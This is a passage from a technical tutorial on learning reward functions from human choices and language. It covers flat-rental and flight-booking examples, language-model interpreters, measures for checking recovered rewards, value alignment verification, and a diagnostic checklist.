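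Sentiment is a crude measure of weight because it depends on how people talk. A renter might say they "adore" balconies and "prefer" low rent, yet refuse to pay an extra $50 a month for a balcony.

Sumers and colleagues also built a version with two assumptions about what speakers imply. If a message names a feature without any sentiment, as in "pink circles", the program treats the mention as positive. After each message, it makes a strongly negative update for every feature the speaker left out. It therefore treats an omission as dislike, whereas Peng and colleagues treat it as indifference. This may suit a game in which the robot can ignore the shapes nobody recommends. If the choice were between flats, the program would infer that a renter who talks only about rent dislikes space.

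Another 148 people then taught the programs live. The table gives the average score as a percentage of the highest possible:

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Sentiment only | 34.7 |
| Neural network trained on earlier games | 35.0 |
| Sentiment with the two assumptions | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The program with the two assumptions did almost as well as human learners, who, unlike the programs, could also see their scores. In a separate test with messages from many teachers, this program scored 58.2 with only descriptions, 50.4 with only praise and criticism, and 31.7 with only instructions. A designer who can ask for only one kind of feedback should therefore probably ask people to describe what they like.

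### Pointing to an option or describing a preference

A renter who looks at flats A and B and says "the bigger one" may be expressing a general love of space, or may just be identifying flat A. Lin and colleagues allow for both. In their model, the probability of the words given the person's weights is

α × P(words | pointing to the best option) + (1 − α) × P(words | describing the weights)

The first term models a person who has their favourite option in mind and picks words that would lead a listener to it. The second term doesn't depend on the current options and models how people with these weights tend to describe their preferences. The number α is the share of the speaker's attention that goes to the current choice, and the researchers set it to 0.5.

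Suppose a renter who wants flat A is equally likely to be a space lover or a commute hater. "The bigger one" and "the closer one" identify A equally well, so either type of renter would say each phrase 50% of the time if they were only pointing to the flat. If they were only describing their preferences, a space lover would say "the bigger one" 90% of the time and a commute hater 10% of the time. Averaging these with the 50% gives 70% for a space lover and 30% for a commute hater, so hearing "the bigger one" raises the probability that the renter is a space lover from 50% to 70%. A model that considered only the choice of flat would stay at 50%, and one that considered only the description would rise to 90%.

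To test the model, Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages from 813 flight-booking games, in which customers wrote messages based on randomly assigned preference weights. In each round, the customer and an assistant saw three flights. Some messages only identified a flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), while others described lasting preferences ("anything but american").

Unlike choices between flights, a description such as "anything but american" can show whether someone dislikes American or likes the other three airlines equally.

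The researchers tested the model on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best. After each message, the model used everything the customer had said so far to estimate the weights, then picked the best flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three:

| What the model knows | Correct flights |
|---|---|
| The flight the words point to | 52.8% |
| The description in the words | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
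| Whichever of the two sources works better in that round | 62.9% |
| The exact weights of one random feature | 43.0% |
| The exact weights of two | 51.5% |
| The exact weights of three | 60.2% |
| The exact weights of four | 64.7% |

Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The combined model did almost as well as knowing three of the eight weights exactly. The 59.1% is unrelated to the earlier 59% limit on naming the exact weights, since picking the right flight doesn't require them. Adding choices to descriptions raised accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points on average, though the difference was statistically significant. The 62.9% comes from an oracle that always uses the right source, so judging better when people are pointing and when they are describing could help more.

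Descriptions help most early on, because customers tend to mention the features with the most extreme weights first, whereas a single choice is compatible with many sets of weights. But customers also tend to repeat themselves. A renter who says for the fifth time that rent matters adds very little information, while a fifth choice can test a new trade-off. In the flight game, the combined model had a statistically significant advantage over descriptions alone once it had received five or more messages.

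The advantage would have been larger if the program had always identified the flight the customer meant, which it did 74% of the time. After six messages, excluding the rounds it got wrong increased the combined model's lead over descriptions alone from about 2 percentage points to 6. A booking app could avoid most of these errors by having customers click on a flight as well as describe what they want.

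### Language models as interpreters

Sumers and colleagues used word lists written for their game to match words to features, and Lin and colleagues trained their models on messages from the flight task. Large language models can interpret statements in a new setting without such lists or task-specific training, but a designer has to decide how much to trust their interpretations.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) addresses this problem for a robot arm that learns from demonstrations and instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o reads the instruction and lists which of 19 measurements, such as the laptop's position, are relevant. The method keeps all 19 measurements, instead of deleting the irrelevant ones, and adds a penalty if the learned reward changes when an irrelevant measurement changes.

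For a linear reward, this penalty is proportional to the absolute value of each omitted feature's weight. Enough data can outweigh it, as we can see by applying a similar penalty when learning from choices. Suppose our renter never mentions size but takes the larger of two flats 69% of the time when they differ only by 10 square metres. If the program subtracts 10 times the absolute size weight from the log-likelihood, the estimated weight is 0.36 after 100 choices and 0.75 after 1,000, close to the true 0.8. Deleting size from the model would keep its weight at zero however many choices were added.

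In simulations, deletion worked well with perfect lists but poorly with GPT-4o's, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. The penalty worked with both. A method that used the instruction only as an extra input to the reward needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the penalty. On a real robot, the penalty with GPT-4o's lists lost 45% less reward to poor choices of movement than that method did.

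The same paper uses demonstrations to clarify vague instructions. If someone says only "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path and infers what the person was avoiding. Its output included the right clarification 76% of the time. With vague instructions, 53% of the measurements on the resulting lists were relevant, compared with 71% after clarification and 79% with instructions that were clear from the start. These tests covered only instructions about a single feature, so they don't show whether the method could clarify several vague preferences at once.

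Another option is to ask people directly whether a feature is relevant. When Forsey-Smerek and colleagues ask about a feature, people can answer that two situations respect it equally well. Someone can use this answer to say that distance from a cold stove makes no difference, so the robot doesn't have to guess this from the person not mentioning it.

A person can also give a reason for each choice. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, the reason must be one item from a list. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) combines reasons with choices between stretches of behaviour, and still uses the Bradley-Terry model for the choices.

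A language model can replace the explicit model of how people speak. In one version of EARS, it answers the questions from a written description of the goal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro each question three times and took the majority answer. This works with any description a person can write, but the assumption about what the description implies is hidden inside the language model, where a statistician can't inspect it as they could inspect α. The three answers may also share the same misreading, which a majority vote can't correct.

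### Letting people correct the inference

Wojtowicz and colleagues have the program make a statement for the person to correct, which reverses the usual order. A language model writes reasons someone might have for choosing each option, then condenses them into 10 features, such as emotional depth and humour for films. Using these features instead of 10 random combinations of the original 4,096 numbers improved predictions of unseen choices by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

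After each of 20 choices, one group could keep or remove each of three inferences, and another could change each to any of five levels, which for films ranged from "skip" to "love". The program averages the corrected levels for each feature and pulls the fitted weights towards them, as with stated weights. The corrections changed accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
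|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Choose a level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the gains were statistically significant, but the small loss was not. The researchers used data from other participants to choose the strength of the pull. For moral dilemmas, a weaker pull than the one used during the experiment nearly always worked better. As with descriptions of flights, corrections helped most when the program had only a few choices to learn from, and the advantage faded as choices accumulated.

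Participants preferred the profiles that included their corrections in every condition and rated the resulting predictions as more accurate, even in the film group whose corrections hadn't improved accuracy. A person's approval of a learned reward function is therefore weak evidence that it will predict their choices better.

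## Checking that the right reward function has been recovered

People can approve of a learned reward function that predicts their choices no better than before, so designers need checks besides approval. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true weights and can compare the learned weights with them. Nobody knows a real renter's true weights, so the designer has to judge the reward function by its predictions or by what software does with it. Even when the true weights are known, the usual measures can disagree with each other.

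### Four measures and one flat

Suppose a statistician estimates weights of −1, −0.5 and 0.5 for our renter, whose true weights are −1, −0.5 and 0.8. The simplest measure of the error is the distance between the two weight vectors, which is the square root of the summed squared errors. Here it is 0.3. Another measure is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Here the cosine is 0.98, which looks excellent.

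Software using the learned weights then chooses between two flats that are equally far from work. One costs $100 a month more and is 16 square metres larger. The larger flat is better by −1 + (1.6 × 0.8) = 0.28 under the true weights, but the software rejects it because it is worse by 0.2 under the learned weights. The renter's regret is 0.28, equivalent to $28 a month.

How often this happens depends on the market. If the three features of flats are independent and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one unit, software using the learned weights picks the better flat in 94% of random pairs, and the average regret is 0.016. When the software picks from 100 flats instead of two, the average regret rises to about 0.07, or $7 a month.

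The fourth measure is accuracy on held-out choices. Our renter sometimes picks the worse flat, so even the true weights would predict only 77.4% of the renter's choices between random pairs. The learned weights would predict 76.6%. We would need about 8,500 held-out choices for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

The table adds two other sets of weights to the comparison:

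| Weights | Distance from the truth | Cosine | Better flat in random pairs | Larger flat in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 94% | Rejects |
| −1, −1, 1 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 92% | Accepts |
| −2, −1, 1.6 | 1.37 | 1.00 | 100% | Accepts |

The crude weights in the second row do worse than the learned ones on every general measure, but they are right about this flat. The third row has the largest distance, even though its weights are just the true weights doubled.

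Regret is the closest of these measures to what the renter cares about, but its size depends on the units of reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore rescale average returns so that 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best possible, and count scores above 0.9 as near-optimal. In the market described above, this score equals the cosine. If larger flats tend to cost more, with a correlation of 0.8 between rent and size, the cosine stays at 0.98, but the score falls to 0.93 and the share of wrong picks rises from 6% to 12%. The cosine also depends on the units of the features. If the statistician recorded size in single square metres, the cosine would be above 0.999, although the software would make the same mistakes.

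### What held-out accuracy misses

Accuracy on held-out choices can be measured without knowing the true weights, which makes it the most practical of the four measures. But it only shows how well the learned reward predicts choices like those in the test. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that software maximising a learned reward changes which options matter. For example, a renter's past choices may include few very large flats, but the software searches thousands of listings for the highest score and could select one.

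Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, but the renter loses nothing if the software misranks two damp basements it would never pick. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) makes the related point that an imperfect reward estimate can still lead to the right behaviour.

In language models, the effect of an error also depends on how training works. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a wrong score for a response the model almost never produces has little effect on training. Some errors even help, because training can stall around common but mediocre responses, and scoring those too low can prevent this. When Shang and colleagues adjusted accuracy for how harmful each error was, it usually correlated better with the trained model's performance, though the correlation could still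 be weak.

It helps to test the recovered reward function on the options the software will face. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports reward model accuracy separately for responses sampled from the language model before training and for responses from an existing data set.

A better fit to people's choices doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave participants training that brought their choices closer to the summed-reward model, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly.

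### Ignoring harmless differences

A good measure should give the same score to every member of an equivalence class. Distance fails because it penalises doubled weights. Cosine ignores the length of the weight vector but can still penalise harmless shifts between mutually exclusive flags. Suppose a customer gives four airlines weights of 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, gives price a weight of −1, and cares about nothing else. A program estimates the price weight correctly but makes every airline weight 0.5 too high. If every flight belongs to one of these airlines, the two sets of weights pick the same flight from every list, even though the distance between them is 1 and their cosine is 0.77.

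Lin and colleagues report distance from the true weights alongside accuracy on new flights, so their distances may include these harmless errors. Subtracting the average airline weight from each airline weight before measuring the distance would remove them.

Regret and accuracy on held-out choices are unaffected by differences in shift or scale, because they depend only on which option each set of weights ranks higher. The likelihood of held-out choices is also unaffected by shift, but it does depend on scale, since doubled weights make overconfident predictions. This overconfidence matters for predicting the renter's choices, but not for picking a flat.

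Rewards for sequences of actions have more harmless differences, including potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues remove them in three steps:

1. Replace each reward function with a standard version. All reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average, get the same version.
2. Divide by the length of the result, which removes the scale.
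3. Measure the distance between the two results.

They prove that this distance limits worst-case regret from above and below. The upper limit guarantees that regret is low when the distance is small. Without the lower limit, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, two reward functions could be far apart even though using one in place of the other would cause very little regret.

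*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced an earlier measure, EPIC, which also ignores shaping and scale and puts an upper limit on the regret of optimal behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that it doesn't limit worst-case regret in their broader sense, which includes suboptimal behaviour. But unlike their measure, EPIC doesn't require knowing how likely each action is to lead to each result.

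A common version of these distances halves the result in the last step, so that the maximum is 1. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that almost all pairs of reward functions are then about 0.5 apart. The formula, however, gives a distance of 0.71 for two vectors at right angles. By either figure, a method that gets within 0.5 of the true reward function may have learned almost nothing.

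The other way to avoid counting harmless differences as errors is to have software maximise the learned reward and then score its behaviour by the true one. This is easy for a list of flats but takes much more work for a robot, where a bad result could come from either the learned reward or the program that maximised it.

### Tests on reward functions drawn at random

How researchers draw random test weights from a parameter space can make a method look better or worse than it would be with real people.

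A coarse grid makes exact recovery easier. If the only possible weights are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, a program can round an estimate of −0.6 to −0.5 and be exactly right, but a real renter's weight could be −0.57. Exclusive flags can instead make exact recovery impossible, as in the flight game.

Test results also depend on the prior. Lin and colleagues drew each weight uniformly from the grid and gave their model a uniform prior over rewards, so the prior matched the actual distribution of customers. In this population, 40% of customers prefer expensive flights and 40% prefer cheap ones. A method whose prior favored customers who like low prices would do badly in this test but probably well with real customers. Lin and colleagues suggest more natural priors as future work.

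Sparsity, the share of features with a weight of zero, can favour one method over another. Peng and colleagues tested reward functions in which one, three or all six features of a mushroom mattered, with two of each kind. They focus on sparse cases because they believe real preferences usually depend on few features. If they are wrong, their largest reported gains would be less relevant. In the flight game, each weight has a one-in-five chance of being zero, so 17% of customers care about all eight features.

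A score also needs a baseline. Guessing is right 50% of the time for pairs and 33% for lists of three, but it is often too easy to beat. With three features, random weight vectors have an average cosine of 0 with the true weights. If we know only that our renter dislikes rent and travel and likes space, random vectors with those signs average 0.84. Weights of −1, −1 and 1 reach 0.97, so a cosine of 0.98 is barely better than what the signs alone can give.

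With real people, the natural baseline is a model of what most people want. This baseline is hard to beat. Chen and colleagues found that personal data barely improved their predictions. When researchers draw preference weights with random signs, there is no majority preference for the baseline to capture, so learning about each person looks more valuable than it may be in practice.

Before collecting data, a designer can run a recovery simulation. This means drawing plausible weights, simulating answers to the planned questions, fitting the model to those answers and comparing the fitted weights with the drawn ones. The simulation should use the number of questions people will actually answer. With the two original types of pair from the fit by hand, 2,000 answers would give the rent weight a standard error of about 0.15, while 20 answers would give a standard error of about 1.5, which is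 larger than the weight.

The simulation should also use realistic noise. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* estimated noise levels from a pilot and then simulated each of 20 sets of true weights 100 times. The pilot suggested a scale of 3.8 for answers about features, but the paper used a more cautious 2.5. It also made some simulated people more or less accurate than the algorithm assumed, which is worth copying because nobody knows the real noise exactly.

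### Assigned preferences and people's own

Simulated people make only the mistakes that the researcher programs into them. To get human answers while still knowing the true reward function, researchers can assign preferences to participants. Lin and colleagues told the customers in their game to pretend to like and dislike assigned flight features. Peng and colleagues taught people to read a reward function and calculate how tasty each mushroom was. In the delivery game, participants learned the rewards by driving around practice maps, and a survey later checked their understanding.

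Such studies test whether people can convey a reward function they know and whether a program can interpret what they convey. They can't test whether people know their own preferences, because the researcher has supplied the weights. A renter who has no idea what 10 minutes of travel is worth to them could still convey an assigned weight of −0.5.

Because preferences in the flight game are assigned, the assistant also can't rely on ordinary expectations, such as a real travel agent's assumption that a customer who doesn't mention price would rather pay less. This makes the game harder than real life in one respect, but it is easier in another because customers can see their exact weights. The results of Lin and colleagues also describe communication at its best, because they come from the highest-scoring games.

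When people use their own preferences, there is no known reward function to compare the learned one with. Designers can instead test its predictions on new choices, preferably from a later session, or ask people to compare the resulting behaviour. The participants who mostly preferred the driving style learned with feature queries were making this kind of comparison. Comparing behaviour can also reveal mistakes that designers would miss if they only copied what people do. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* cites an earlier finding that people think they want a self-driving car to drive as they do, when they actually want a more defensive one.

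Forsey-Smerek and colleagues had 12 people judge four unlabelled versions of a robot's calibrated feature, fitted to 0, 25, 50 or 100 of their answers. Ratings rose up to 50 answers and then levelled off. The version fitted to no answers gave people a baseline. Without one, a preference for one method over another doesn't show that either is good.

Another option is to compare the software's behaviour with a person's. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) measured how far a simulated robot's path strayed from a human's in places new to the robot, and found that the two paths stayed close. This measure can penalise harmless differences, since two equally good routes around a building may be far apart.

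If our renter sees only the software's top pick, the error in the size weight could go unnoticed, because that pick might be a good flat anyway. The designer should also show the renter some flats that the software narrowly rejected, without saying which ones it rejected. The larger flat at $100 more would expose the mistake.

### A short exam for software

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) develop a systematic way to choose such questions. They compare it to a driving test. The examiner checks only whether the software's weights lead to the right behaviour, without trying to learn the exact weights.

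Many sets of weights lead to the same best behaviour. To find them, Brown and colleagues compare each best action with each worse one in every situation the software could face. For each pair, they calculate the difference in the total of each feature that the software can expect from then on, discounting later amounts. When these differences are multiplied by the software's weights and added together, the result must be greater than zero. Each requirement limits the acceptable weights to one side of a plane, and weights pass if they meet every requirement. A result of zero isn't enough, because if every weight were zero, all behaviour would count as optimal.

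Many of the requirements are redundant, and a linear program can remove them. Suppose software for our renter will face only five choices. One offers 20 extra square metres for $100 more, but any weights that handle the first two choices below correctly will also handle that one, so four questions are enough:

| The better flat, compared with the other | What the software must believe |
|---|---|
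| $100 dearer, 16 square metres larger | 10 square metres are worth more than $62.50 |
| $100 cheaper, 10 square metres smaller | 10 square metres are worth less than $100 |
| $100 dearer, 30 minutes closer | 10 minutes are worth more than $33 |
| $100 cheaper, 10 minutes further away | 10 minutes are worth less than $100 |

Weights of −1, −0.5 and 0.5 fail the first question. Weights of −2, −1.2 and 1.7 pass all four, although they are five times as far from the true weights. The same four questions can test any software that uses these three features. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot on a small island had to reach a goal without entering the water, and two questions were enough.

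The guarantee holds only if the software consistently maximises a weighted sum of features that the examiner also uses, and its answers come from the same reward function as its actions. The examiner must also know the true weights and the environment. Brown and colleagues prove that if the examiner can only watch what the software does, no finite number of observations can verify exact alignment, because software that acts partly at random might happen to do the right thing every time. For example, software that picks the wrong flat 1% of the time has an 82% chance of getting through 20 observations without a mistake.

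When the true weights are unknown, the examiner can build the exam from a person's choices. In simulated driving with simulated people, the best exams gave the correct result for every candidate, and one of them used only six of the original 100 questions. In a first pilot with real people's choices, the exam was 72% accurate.

Human error is a particular problem here because the most useful questions are between options of nearly equal value. Under the Bradley-Terry model, our renter would answer all four questions in the table correctly only 12% of the time, and each wrong answer would go into the marking scheme. Brown and colleagues' version for real people can leave out questions with a small estimated difference in value, but the test then passes software that makes small mistakes.

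A test for one environment doesn't automatically cover another. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially designed environments could be enough to test the software, within a chosen tolerance, for all environments with the same states and reward function. But the tester would have to be able to design both environments freely and see everything the software would do in them.

*Goal Alignment* (2023) relaxes a different assumption, that the person understands how the machine works. Its method chooses questions using the person's beliefs about the machine, which may be mistaken. In early tests, this let the machine find a plan guaranteed to meet the person's true goal with fewer questions.

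### A checklist

When a check fails, the way it fails often points to the cause:

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are enormous or the fit never settles | Separated answers, or features that never vary separately | Check for separation and check the rank of the feature differences |
| A weight has an implausible sign | A missing feature, or a strong penalty with few answers | Add the feature or vary the penalty |
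| Weights change when the questions change | People are not using a weighted sum of these features | Compare predicted and observed frequencies for each type of pair |
| Answers differ more between sessions than within one | The person's weights change over time | Fit each session separately, with a shared average |
| Stated and inferred weights disagree | Different ranges, noisy estimates or poor self-knowledge | Convert to the same ranges and correct for noise before blaming the person |
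| Weights are far from the truth but regret is low | A harmless difference in scale or between flags | Standardise both sets of weights first |
| Predictions are accurate but decisions are poor | The test choices don't resemble the software's options | Measure regret on realistic lists |
| The method works in simulation but not with people | Too many simulated answers, too little noise or a matching prior | Repeat the simulation with realistic numbers |
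| The method works with assigned preferences but not with people's own | People can convey weights but don't know their own | Ask about specific trade-offs and test on new choices |
| Personal weights predict no better than average ones | Too few answers from each person, or similar tastes | Pull each person's weights towards the average |
| Software does well in one market and badly in another | The first market never revealed some of the weights | Ask about invented options that break the old correlations |
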